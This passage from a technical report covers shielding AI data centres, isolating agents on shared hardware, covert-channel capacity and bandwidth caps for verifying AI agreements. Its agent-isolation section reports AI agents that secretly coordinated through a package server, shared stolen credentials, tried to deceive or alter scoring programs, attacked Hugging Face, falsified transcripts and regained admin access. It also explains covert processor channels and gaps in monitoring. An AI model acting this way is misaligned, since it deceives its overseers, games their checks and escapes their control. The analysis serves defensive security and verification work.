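so each further 10 dB of attenuation divides the capacity by ten. Suppose a channel in this range has a capacity of 1,000 bits per second. With another 40 dB, the capacity falls to 0.1 bits per second and a 256-bit key takes about 43 minutes. With 60 dB it takes three days, and with 100 dB about 81 years. If the signal starts out stronger than the noise, the first decibels reduce the capacity by less and the defender needs more of them.

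### How a metal enclosure blocks radio waves

A conductive enclosure, or Faraday cage, weakens waves in two ways. When a radio wave hits metal, it drives currents in the surface, and these currents produce a wave that travels back. This is reflection. The rest of the wave enters the metal, where it loses energy as heat. This is absorption, and its strength depends on the skin depth $\delta$, the distance over which the field falls to about 37% of its strength:

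$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\pi f \mu}}$$

Here $f$ is the frequency, and $\rho$ and $\mu$ are the metal's resistivity and magnetic permeability. Permeability describes how strongly the metal responds to a magnetic field. Each skin depth of metal absorbs about 8.7 dB, so high frequencies are much easier to stop than low ones.

| Frequency | Skin depth in copper | Absorption by copper foil 0.1 mm thick |
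|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz | 9.2 mm | 0.1 dB |
| 10 kHz | 0.65 mm | 1.3 dB |
| 1 MHz | 0.065 mm | 13 dB |
| 1 GHz | 0.002 mm | About 420 dB |

Reflection from copper adds about 78 dB to these figures for a distant source at 1 GHz, so even foil thinner than a hair is more than enough at phone frequencies. But metal reflects slow magnetic fields from a nearby source poorly, and thin copper barely absorbs them. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* mentions a result that fits this, in which researchers used magnetic fields to get information out of an air-gapped computer inside a Faraday cage.

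The one magnetic channel in the table reached up to 5 bits per second, though other designs may be faster. Thick magnetic steel and distance both weaken the signal. Close to a small source, a magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance, so moving the receiver from 10 cm to 1 m away reduces the received power by 60 dB. That is more than most practical walls achieve at such low frequencies.

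An enclosure can weaken incoming signals as well as outgoing ones. In *Talking to the Airgap*, researchers sent signals to a board with no shield, in a plastic case, in the same case wrapped in aluminium foil, and in a purpose-built shielding box. They confirmed that shielding can reduce the board's sensitivity to outside signals, but caution that robust shielding is difficult in practice and that testers have to check every path by which a signal could enter.

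### Doors, vents and cables

The metal is usually the most effective part of a shielded room. Decibels of shielding from successive barriers add up, so a 60 dB rack inside a 40 dB room gives about 100 dB. But signals can bypass a barrier through a gap, so a room with gaps shields only about as well as its worst opening.

An attenuation of 100 dB divides the power by ten billion. Suppose a room has walls of this quality, and 1% of the radio power inside reaches a worn door seal that attenuates it by only 30 dB. The share of the power that escapes is then

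$$0.01 \times 10^{-3} + 0.99 \times 10^{-10} \approx 10^{-5}$$

This is an attenuation of 50 dB. The worn seal lets out 100,000 times as much power as the walls do, so better walls would make no noticeable difference.

Even a very thin gap can leak badly, because leakage depends mostly on the gap's length. As a rule of thumb, waves pass freely through a gap once it is half a wavelength long, which is 15 cm at 1 GHz and 1.5 cm at 10 GHz. Shielded doors therefore have a continuous row of springy metal contacts around the frame, which make poorer electrical contact as they wear, bend or get dirty.

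A shielded room also needs air, which can enter through a honeycomb panel made of many narrow metal tubes side by side. Each tube blocks waves that are too long to fit inside it, and the attenuation grows with the tube's length. A cell 5 mm wide and 20 mm deep attenuates a 10 GHz signal by about 100 dB. A copper wire run through one of the cells can carry signals of any frequency past the shield.

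Optical fibre can pass through such a tube safely if the cable has no metal reinforcement or the installer removes it. Power must come in on metal wires, so each wire needs a filter where it crosses the shield. The filter passes the 50 or 60 Hz current the equipment runs on and blocks much higher frequencies.

Since the openings determine the result, testers measure the finished room instead of relying on the manufacturer's figure for the metal. IEEE 299, a standard test method, covers rooms at least 2 m long in each dimension and normally frequencies from 9 kHz to 18 GHz. The tester places a transmitting and a receiving antenna a fixed distance apart with nothing between them, measures the received power $P_1$, and then measures $P_2$ with the wall between the antennas. The shielding effectiveness is

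$$SE = 10 \log_{10}\frac{P_1}{P_2}$$

The tester repeats this at doors, seams and vents, at several frequencies. To confirm 100 dB, the receiver has to detect a signal ten billion times weaker than the first one, so a cheap instrument may be far too insensitive to measure the room's full shielding. The test also doesn't cover light, sound or slow changes in the power supply.

### What governments require

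The US government's rules on emanations are called TEMPEST. *MIL-HDBK-232A*, a US military handbook, uses the term for measures to control revealing emanations and distinguishes these from the RED/BLACK concept, which keeps equipment that handles readable classified information ("red") apart from equipment that handles only encrypted or unclassified information ("black"). Without this separation, a signal from a red machine could get onto a black cable that leaves the building.

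A defence checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST* (2025) gives minimum distances for tactical settings. Red equipment must be at least 1 m from black lines connected to a radio transmitter, and at least 30 cm from black wires that leave the inspectable space directly. The inspectable space is the area around the equipment where interception is impractical or where the organisation has the legal power to find and remove a listening device. STIG Viewer's companion entry on cables requires 5 cm between red wires and the riskiest black ones, or 15 cm if they run in parallel for more than 30 m, unless metal conduit or an enclosed tray separates them. TEMPEST specialists can require more.

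Much of the underlying guidance is old, and only part of it is public. The National Security Agency (NSA) released NSTISS's *Red/Black Installation Guidance* (1995) after a freedom-of-information appeal, along with other TEMPEST documents, some of them only in part. A private company can copy the published distances and construction methods but may not be able to check them against the threats they were meant to counter.

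The rules for whole rooms are easier to obtain. US intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which must comply with Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) requires radio shielding only when a TEMPEST specialist directs it because signals from the facility's electronics would still be too strong at the edge of the inspectable space. A facility on a large fenced site can therefore need less shielding.

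One suggested wall has a layer of foil between plywood and plasterboard. Windows can't open, and the walls must have as few openings as possible. Electricity should enter at a single point, and metal pipes may need grounding or a section that doesn't conduct. Many of these rules serve several purposes, and their effect on radio signals is easy to overestimate. For example, large ducts need steel bars about 15 cm apart, which keep a person out but let phone signals through.

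At the basic level, the rules on sound require only that people outside the room can't understand loud speech, though they may hear it faintly. Under the specification, this protection is not meant to stop deliberate interception with technical equipment, so certification doesn't guarantee that a room blocks a covert channel that uses fan noise.

ICD 705 treats phones and similar devices as a risk to assess rather than banning them outright. Inside the United States, officials may admit a device if they assess its risk and can reduce it to low. Radio transmitters also need a valid mission-related reason and approval involving a TEMPEST specialist, and medical devices go through a separate review. An AI developer could apply a simpler rule to its most sensitive rooms and ban all such devices except medical ones.

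ICD 705 sets no specific shielding figure, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*. NSA 94-106, a separate specification for shielded enclosures, requires up to 100 dB at 10 GHz. A room needs metal on all six sides, special doors, filters and treatment of every opening to reach that level. Foil walls won't reach 100 dB, especially since most pipes and cables in a typical ICD 705 room pass through the foil untreated. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025), a contractor's guide, gives a target of at least 40 dB, but this figure doesn't come from the specification in force.

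*In Compliance Magazine* reports that people in the industry often cite the two documents interchangeably. If one builder aims for 40 dB and another for 100 dB, a million times as much power escapes from the first room as from the second. A contract should therefore state the attenuation, the frequency range and the test method.

NIST's catalogue of security controls is less specific. Its control on emissions, as reproduced in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, requires organisations to follow national policies according to how sensitive or classified their information is. A developer without classified information might reasonably conclude that the control requires nothing of it. NIST's wireless controls are more useful. They include disabling unneeded built-in wireless functions, and choosing antennas and power levels that make signals harder to receive outside the site.

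The rules for secure rooms are also changing. A January 2025 memo gave existing rooms until the end of 2028 to meet ICD 705, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), but the government withdrew the requirement for compliance plans in May 2026. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) told landlords that a new version of the rules already required shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, but Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* reports that the 2021 specification still applies while a revision is pending. Planning, building and approving a secure room usually takes 12 to 24 months or longer, so a company that starts now could finish under different rules.

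### Shielding an AI data centre

Few commercial operators follow any of these rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used data-centre security standards with the needs of sites that train frontier models, and finds that the standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations outside classified environments. An ordinary security certificate is therefore little evidence that anyone has measured a site's emanations.

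To fill this gap, the SL5 draft requires radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning around every area with network access to protected information, and bans wireless devices there. It also requires shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106 for the machines in the weight enclaves that process protected models. The draft acknowledges that AI data centres may need additions to ICD 705, which was written mainly for offices and similar rooms.

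Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. If a site draws 300 megawatts and the cooling air warms by 10 °C, it needs about 25,000 cubic metres of air every second. At 3 metres per second, that air would have to pass through about 8,300 square metres of honeycomb panel, more than the area of a football pitch. Water carries the same heat at about 7 cubic metres per second, so liquid cooling needs far smaller openings.

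A single 100-kilowatt rack would need about 2.8 square metres of honeycomb, more than twice the area of a typical rack door. A shielded rack for AI chips therefore almost certainly needs liquid cooling, with each pipe joined to the shield where it enters.

Power is harder to deal with. At 400 volts, 300 megawatts requires about 430,000 amperes in each of three phases, and every conductor that crosses a shield needs a filter. The filters also have to let the supply current through, so they can't hide slow changes in how much power the site uses. An intruder who could start and stop a large job might use these changes to signal to someone monitoring the supply, though probably very slowly. Batteries that smooth the load would help, and some operators may want them anyway to protect the grid connection.

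Noise from the surrounding equipment probably drowns out a single compromised server for a listener outside the fence. But if an intruder makes many servers vary their activity in step, their signals reinforce each other while unrelated noise adds up more slowly. Background noise can therefore help, but an operator shouldn't count on it.

Shielding an entire campus to 100 dB would be very expensive, and the published rates don't justify it for protecting the weights alone. The money would be better spent putting the systems that store cryptographic keys in a small shielded room with filtered power. The room would use kilowatts instead of megawatts, so its vents and filters could be small. Any machine that uses a key can still emit signals that reveal it, so decryption should take place in that room or in chips designed to keep the key secret.

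For the main halls, an operator gets most of the benefit from ordinary measures: banning phones, microphones and unneeded wireless hardware, covering lights, running fibre between rooms, and keeping a wide perimeter. These work well against an outsider with a receiver beyond the fence, but less well against a receiver already inside, such as a compromised cooling-system sensor with its own network connection. Security staff therefore need to include building equipment when they look for possible receivers. They also have to deal separately with shared hardware, because programs on the same processor can signal to each other without sending anything through the air.

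Shielded racks make sense for a developer that expects a state to target it and accepts slower repairs. Technicians in a large cluster replace failed parts all the time, and each time they open a rack door, they create a temporary gap in the shield. Shielding is also more worthwhile if the developer wants to protect short research secrets as well as weights, because a short secret can leak as easily as a cryptographic key.

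Shielding weakens signals without removing them, and thin metal barely affects slowly changing magnetic fields. Fisher, the Honeywell security manager who wrote the Security Industry Association article, therefore goes too far when he describes a properly built SCIF as immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping. He puts the cost of building one at several times that of normal office space. Stolley and colleagues warn that adding shielding to an existing building may cost more than rebuilding it. A developer unsure how much shielding it will need can at least plan, before construction begins, to group its key systems in one room, bring power in at one point and leave space for filters.

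## Keeping AI agents on shared equipment apart

Caps, data diodes and shielded rooms keep data from leaving a site, but they don't stop AI agents inside the site from exchanging data with each other. A developer may run thousands of agents at once on shared machines. OpenAI intends to keep its agents isolated from one another in most training and testing, though for some tasks it lets a model delegate work to other agents and talk to them. Isolation matters in testing because a score should measure what one agent can do. It also matters for security because agents that communicate can combine flaws and passwords they found separately.

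### The agents' message board

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began the ExploitGym runs that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes during these runs. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. METR evaluates AI models independently of their developers. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

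The agents communicated through Artifactory, OpenAI's package server, which wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could see what others were downloading, and any agent with permission to install packages could leave text for others to read. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Traffic peaked on 11 July, and by that afternoon about 60% of it related to the attack.

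At first the agents mostly asked each other questions. Later they mainly shared information, including tools, files and login credentials. One agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials it had found in a public dataset, so agents in later runs could use them too. Agents given impossible tasks worked out how to produce the "flag", the piece of data that proves success, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. So they started joint projects to deceive or alter the scoring program, one of which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

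One agent coordinated some of the work on these projects, sending about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents used labels such as HOLD and VETO to manage the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the group. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones none of them could have reached alone. They also spread a mistaken belief among themselves, since the check they were trying to defeat was, as far as METR knows, never implemented by OpenAI.

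METR's total is probably slightly low, because its data only partly covered the smaller boards that the agents also used. Its percentages are less certain, because METR had to delegate much of the analysis of more than a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

The communication began on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing database file left a note on Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day. On 20 July, ten weeks later, OpenAI disabled the 311 storage areas that agents used for messages.

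Staff had several chances to stop the agents' messaging earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board. Staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, although responders had already traced the activity to agents using Artifactory as an improvised board. After the server failed and staff rebuilt it in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand its importance. By 8 July agents had a new board, with messages in the names of stored items instead of their contents.

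The cryptographer Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticises OpenAI for acting only once the server had crashed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the company admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The response may have been late partly because none of the alerts was designed to detect agents talking to each other. The alert in June came from a scan of the internal network, the one on 5 July followed the crash, and the one on 19 July concerned unusual account activity, so staff came across the board while looking into something else.

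OpenAI's later review of one training run found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Operators therefore can't assume agents will ignore a channel just because nobody told them about it.

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that someone outside the sandbox should fetch software packages and put them in a read-only location. Agents could then install the software without being able to leave messages or anything else for one another on a shared package server. The operator would also have to erase other shared storage between runs, because agents can use what earlier agents left there even if the two groups never run at the same time. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material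 that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access.

### When agents share a processor

After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment and required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had asked agents in separate virtual machines to communicate, and that they did so through the processor hardware the machines shared, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026).

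Removing the network does not separate programs that share a physical component. Programs on one processor compete for its time and memory, so the activity of one can affect how fast another runs. This can happen even when the programs run in separate virtual machines with no network connection and no shared files. An air gap around the building doesn't prevent it either, because both programs are inside the building.

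The tests show that agents can use such a channel, but they are weak evidence of whether agents would do so unprompted. In most cases OpenAI told the agents which channel to try or gave them a protocol. The agents also had source code and configuration details for the system. Most of the channels were slow and hard for the models to exploit. However, the agents in July found their own way to communicate through Artifactory without being asked.

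A channel through a processor is also much less convenient than a message board. A board keeps messages for anyone who arrives later, while programs that signal through a processor have to be on the same machine at the same time and agree on a code. If 1,200 willing agents were spread at random among 30,000, with ten agents on each machine, only about 31% of them would share a machine with another willing agent. A large group could form only if agents moved between machines or had some other way to pass messages on.

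### How much such a channel can carry

The simplest model of a covert channel has a sender that transmits one of two symbols, 0 or 1, and a receiver that sometimes reads the wrong one because of other activity on the machine. If the sender transmits $R$ symbols per second and each has a probability $p$ of arriving wrong, independently of the others, the capacity in bits per second is

$$C = R\,(1 - H(p))$$

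where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H(p)$ is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain the receiver is about each symbol. It is 0 if there are no errors, so every symbol carries a full bit. At $p = 0.5$ it is 1 and the capacity is zero, because the receiver could do as well by guessing. If every symbol arrived wrong, the capacity would again be $R$, since the receiver could flip them all.

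An argument similar to Shannon's about balls in a sphere explains why $H(p)$ is subtracted. A block of $n$ symbols can arrive in $2^n$ forms. Random errors will probably turn a given message into one of about $2^{nH(p)}$ of these forms, and the receiver can tell messages apart only if their sets of likely forms barely overlap. That leaves room for about $2^{n(1-H(p))}$ messages, or $1-H(p)$ bits per symbol.

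At 1,000 symbols a second with 10% errors, $H(0.1)$ is about 0.469 and the capacity is about 531 bits per second. Sending a kilobyte would take about 15 seconds, and a terabyte about 480 years.

An operator who measures a channel at only one speed may underestimate its capacity. Sending faster usually causes more errors, but the extra symbols can make up for them. If the same channel had 30% errors at 5,000 symbols a second, its capacity would rise to about 594 bits per second. With 40% errors at 10,000 symbols a second, it would fall to about 290. The operator needs the highest capacity over all usable speeds, and has to add up the capacities of any channels that agents can use at once. A sender with more than two distinguishable symbols could also exceed the capacity calculated for two.

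Real hardware can exceed these example rates. Tom's Hardware mentions a 2017 demonstration in which two virtual machines in Amazon's cloud communicated through shared hardware fast enough to support a remote login session.

### The thresholds of 1985

In 1985 the US Defense Department published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which gave computers security ratings. For the higher ratings, developers had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate how fast each could carry data. The department considered a rate above 100 bits per second high, partly because many older terminals ran at about that speed. It considered rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, since removing every slow channel could be very costly.

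The criteria were written for computers that hold information at several levels of secrecy, where the main concern was a program passing secrets to someone without clearance. The table shows what the thresholds would mean for AI agents. The last column uses the example channel with 10% errors.

| What one agent sends | Size | At 1 bit/s | At 100 bit/s | At 531 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signal to start | 1 bit | 1 second | 0.01 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
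| A choice among 1,000 agreed plans | 10 bits | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| A cryptographic key | 256 bits | 4 minutes | 3 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| A 500-word page | 3 kilobytes | 7 hours | 4 minutes | 45 seconds |
| A model's weights | 1 terabyte | 250,000 years | 2,500 years | 480 years |

Even the "high" threshold is more than strict enough to protect the weights. But a channel the department would have accepted can carry a start signal in one second and a key in a few minutes. The 1985 thresholds are therefore too loose for agents that have already agreed on a plan and only need to choose when to act.

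They are more useful against the kind of cooperation that happened in July. Those agents started without a plan, so they had to exchange research, tools and assignments. If the 70,000 items averaged 200 bytes, they would total 14 megabytes, or roughly 250 bits per second over the five days. The real total may well have been much larger because of the files. At 1 bit per second, a single channel would have carried only about 55 kilobytes in that time, or around 18 pages. That probably wouldn't have been enough for hundreds of agents to organise a joint research project, though it could have been enough to pass on a few of the stolen credentials.

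A limit on total bits suits agents better than a limit on rate alone. If two agents share a machine for an hour and their channel carries 1 bit per second, they can exchange at most 450 bytes. An operator can reduce that total by shortening the runs or moving agents more often, as long as a moved agent doesn't carry messages to its new neighbours. No such limit can prevent coordination entirely, because copies of the same model in the same situation may choose the same plan without communicating.

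### What separation costs

The most reliable remedy is to give each agent its own machine. If each agent needs 4 of a server's 64 processor cores, this takes 16 times as many servers as sharing would, although an operator could reduce the waste by buying smaller ones. The machines must also not share writable storage or any other service that agents could use to exchange messages.

Even if each agent's program runs on its own machine, the model runs on AI chips that usually serve many agents at once. One agent's requests can slow the replies to another, so in principle agents could also communicate through these chips. If one copy of a model normally serves 100 agents, giving each agent its own copy could require up to 100 times as many chips, which few developers would accept for ordinary training. It would be cheaper to share each copy only among agents that have permission to communicate,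 or to send replies at fixed times so that their timing doesn't depend on other agents' requests.

Partitioned hardware gives each agent on a machine a fixed share of the cores and memory. This costs less than separate machines, but an agent can't use another agent's idle capacity. The weakness is that designers have to divide every component that matters. Two agents with separate cores may still share the connection to main memory, for example. If software sets the partitions, as it often does, an agent that takes over the whole machine can change them.

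With scheduled access, agents take turns using a component, and the system clears it between turns. Every turn has to last the same time, even if the agent has no work to do, because if a turn ended early, the next agent could learn something about the previous one. If agents are busy only 30% of the time, fixed turns leave the component idle for the other 70%. Scheduling works well for small components that agents use briefly, but it would waste a lot of capacity on expensive AI chips.

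Noise is easier to add but gives a weaker guarantee. For the channel with 1,000 symbols a second, the operator would have to raise the error rate from 10% to about 48% to bring the capacity below 1 bit per second. Random delays large enough to do this could slow legitimate work considerably. Slowing the channel is more effective when it is possible. With the error rate still at 10%, a limit of fewer than 2 symbols a second would achieve the same result. One way to slow the channel is to give programs less precise clocks, but some software needs accurate time, and programs may find other ways to measure it.

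| Remedy | What it does to the channel | Main cost | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine per agent | Removes channels inside the machine | Many more machines | Shared storage, services or AI chips |
| Partitioned hardware | Removes channels through the divided parts | Unused capacity in each part | Parts that nobody divided |
| Added noise | Lowers capacity | Slower work | Agents can repeat symbols and send for longer |
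| Scheduled access | Removes channels through the scheduled part | Idle turns and time spent clearing | Incomplete clearing or turns of varying length |
| Monitoring | Leaves capacity unchanged but may shorten its use | Computing power and staff time | Missed signals and slow responses |

According to Engadget, OpenAI says it has added monitoring to spot when models try to collaborate. Ordinary network monitoring can't detect collaboration through a processor channel, because the channel produces no network traffic. Reading the agents' reasoning is more promising, since the July agents discussed the board openly. One wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the board.

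It is less clear how far the records can be trusted. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as if they had run different commands. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may refer to different records, but an operator should collect evidence of processor activity from outside the virtual machines as well as reading what agents write.

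The response also has to be fast. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that on 20 September OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's unauthorised internet use within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and staff ended the run about two and a half hours later. In that time, the example channel could carry about 600 kilobytes, or 200 pages of text, while a channel limited to 1 bit per second could carry about a third of a page. Lowering the capacity therefore reduces the harm from a slow response. According to the same report, outside evaluators had not verified all of OpenAI's fixes.

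For most training, a reasonable compromise is to use read-only package storage, erase shared storage between runs, and let agents share a machine only if they are allowed to communicate. The operator can reserve separate machines for tests where cooperation would do the most harm, such as hacking tests with the model's safeguards turned off.

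## Limiting links between chips and data centres

Slow links can also give outsiders evidence about what a data centre is doing. Suppose several governments agree to stop training larger AI models but keep running existing ones. Each would want proof that the others were complying, but none would want foreign inspectors to read its code or copy its weights. An operator could instead divide its chips into small groups connected only by slow links. The groups then can't easily combine for one large training run, and an inspector can check this by examining the equipment, without knowing what the chips are computing.

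### Why training needs faster links

Engineers can divide a large model between chips by splitting each layer across several chips, putting different layers on different chips, or, in models made of many specialised parts, giving each chip some of the parts. Training and inference (running a finished model) both use these methods, which create heavy traffic within a group of dozens or hundreds of chips.

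Training usually also uses data parallelism. To get through enough text, a developer trains many copies of the model at once, each on different text. At every step, each copy calculates a gradient, a suggested adjustment to every learned number in the model. The copies then average their gradients so that they all make the same change. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) explains that each of these methods creates its own pattern of traffic. Averaging moves an amount of data comparable to the size of the whole model. Copies that only answer questions don't need to average anything, because one user's answer doesn't depend on another's.

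*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much more communication between groups of chips is needed for training than for answering questions, using DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters (learned numbers). At 2 bytes each, the model's gradients take up 1.34 terabytes (TB). A group of chips that sends and receives that much every 10 seconds needs more than 260 gigabytes (GB) per second. When 72 chips use the same model to answer questions, they produce at most about 10,000 tokens per chip per second, or 1.4 megabytes (MB) per second in total. Training therefore needs over 100,000 times as much communication between groups. Both figures are rough, but even if the ratio were 100 times too high, training would still need over 1,000 times as much, which leaves plenty of room to set a limit between the two.

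### What an inspector would check

MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes dividing chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. It estimates that this could be ready in one to two years with specialised network equipment, inspections and cameras. Chips that can communicate quickly only with a fixed set of other chips would take three to five years, and operators would have to replace their hardware.

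An inspector would have to count the chips in each pod, trace every cable that leaves it, and confirm that all outside traffic passes through the limiter. Cameras would then show whether anyone added a cable between visits. Someone would also have to look inside the servers for undeclared network cards or radios, but the inspector wouldn't need to read any code.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher, built a small software version of this arrangement. The company that owns the chips is the "prover", and the auditor is the "verifier". They first agree on a limit for the data rate between servers. The default is 1 to 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s), but the prover can try to negotiate a higher limit if its services need one. The prover then installs the verifier's monitoring program on every server. It must also attest that the program covers all links between servers and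 that nobody has altered the figures. The verifier checks the program's reports against the limit.

The test cluster had two servers with two NVIDIA A100 chips each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while answering questions in text averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. The researchers also tested image and video generation, which they had worried might exceed the limit. Image generation came closest, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second (8 Mbit/s) therefore allowed all three services but would have kept the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

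The limit that worked for four chips won't carry over directly to a real data centre. The researchers estimate that 72 busy chips running DeepSeek-R1 would send 1.4 MB of text per second, which already exceeds it. The limit has to rise with the size of the pod and suit the kind of service. Loading a model is another problem, since a 2 TB model would take 23 days to enter a pod at 1 MB per second. The researchers suggest that a server the verifier trusts could inspect the weights and then let them in at full speed.

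### Measuring traffic or reading it

The main alternative is a network tap, which copies the traffic and lets a verifier examine its content. For example, a tap could record a sample of prompts and answers, and a second cluster could re-run the prompts to confirm that the declared model produced those answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another way to use the content, which is to fingerprint all the data on the link between a data centre and the outside world.

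A limiter only has to measure the amount and rate of traffic, so everything that passes through it can stay encrypted. This makes it much easier for rival countries to accept, but it also means the verifier learns less. A limiter can't show which of two models is answering questions, or whether a pod is training a small model of its own. Tapping the traffic and re-running the computation could detect both, but the verifier would need machines that both sides trusted with the weights and users' data.

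Taps are also harder to build for the fast links inside a cluster. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists several unsolved hardware questions, including whether the light in a fibre is still strong enough after a splitter diverts part of it. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration on chips that only run models. An operator could install limiters first and add taps once the hardware is ready.

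### How the limit could fail

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version "trivially spoofable" because the prover controls the machines that report the traffic. A rate limiter built as a fixed circuit that is open to inspection would solve this problem. They report that another group, Amodo, has prototyped limits on individual server trays using programmable network cards.

The monitoring also covers only the main network connection and the links inside each server, so it could miss traffic on an unmonitored management network. It takes readings 15 seconds apart and could miss short bursts between them, so the researchers added an alert for traffic above 2 gigabytes in an hour, which catches these bursts. A hard cap avoids the sampling problem, but it also works only on the links it covers. Covert channels remain possible, though the ones researchers have measured are far too slow to carry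 ordinary gradients.

The cap would also fail in some cases where the equipment worked perfectly, because it is designed for training that adjusts all of a model's weights on large amounts of text. LoRA trains a small add-on instead, so there is much less to exchange. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is also a problem. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* points out that much of this work is generating the attempts, which is ordinary inference, so a cap may slow it very little. Pods would still need regular copies of the updated weights, so inspectors could make such training harder by limiting how often an operator may load a model at full speed. This gap is bigger than it would have been a few years ago because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

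The pod also has to stay small. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) reports that current pods with electrical links have about 72 to 144 chips, but describes optical designs for more than 1,152. If efficient inference comes to require pods that large, each pod will be able to do much more training without sending anything through the limiter.

The researchers propose experiments that address many of these points. They want to repeat the tests on newer chips with realistic fast links, and have skilled attackers try to defeat a more secure version. They also want to look for the worst cases on both sides, meaning legitimate services with unusually heavy traffic and dangerous training with unusually light traffic, such as reinforcement learning and LoRA. Finally, they want a way to calculate a suitable limit without running every workload first. The search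 for worst cases seems the most urgent, because better hardware can't fix a limit that allows the wrong kind of training, though it can fix a false report.

### A design with random routing

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by the verification technology company Lucid Computing, proposes a second obstacle alongside the bandwidth cap. Each pod would be just large enough to run today's largest models, and a router would send each incoming request to a random pod. Pods could not contact each other directly.

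The design is meant to prevent the training of models much larger than current ones. Lucid estimates that a frontier model has 6 trillion parameters and that one rack of 72 chips, with 13.5 TB of fast memory, can run it. Training a model ten times that size requires at least 480 TB of memory for the weights and the other numbers tracked during training. The model would therefore need about 36 pods, which would have to pass intermediate results to each other in a particular order at every step. With random routing, most of those results would arrive at the wrong pod.

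Lucid recommends a cap of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) for each pod, which is 125 times the limit in the MIRI prototype. It chose this figure so that a busy service handling many images would have at least twice the capacity it needs. It estimates that an operator who tried to train the larger model anyway would need at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. A cap of 10 Gbit/s would reduce that factor to 35.

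These figures deserve caution because an AI research tool generated the analysis behind them, and nobody had built or attacked the design when Lucid published it. In the analysis, the factor is about 140 if two unproven techniques succeed. It could fall to about 25 if operators could choose which pods share a router, so Lucid wants auditors to assign pods at random and reshuffle them regularly.

Even if the estimates are right, the design doesn't prevent training runs small enough for a single pod. On Lucid's assumptions, one pod would need about 110 years for a training run of $10^{27}$ operations, roughly the size of a current frontier run. A run a hundredth of that size would take only about 13 months and could be done without using the capped links. An agreement that relied on this design could therefore prohibit much larger models but not all new ones.

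The pods would also be less convenient to use. They could only answer requests, so web searches and code would have to run on machines outside the pods. Each new message might reach a different pod, so it would have to include the whole conversation. Lucid expects that ordinary services would need modest changes, but that researchers would face much more disruption because they often install software and debug programs on the machines that run the model.

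### A trillion-parameter example

A trillion-parameter model has 2 TB of gradients at 2 bytes per parameter. Sending them once takes 160 seconds at 100 Gbit/s, about 4.4 hours at 1 Gbit/s, and 23 days at 8 Mbit/s. If each training step takes 10 seconds of computing, chips that exchange gradients after every step would spend most of their time waiting, even at 100 Gbit/s.

But a developer can exchange updates less often and compress them. Let $t$ be the computing time per step, $H$ the number of steps between exchanges, $S$ the size of the update in bits, $c$ the compression factor and $R$ the speed of the link. If computing stops during each exchange, the share of time that the chips spend computing is

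$$U = \frac{Ht}{Ht + S/(cR)}$$

| Exchange | 100 Gbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 8 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, uncompressed | 6% | 0.06% | 0.0005% |
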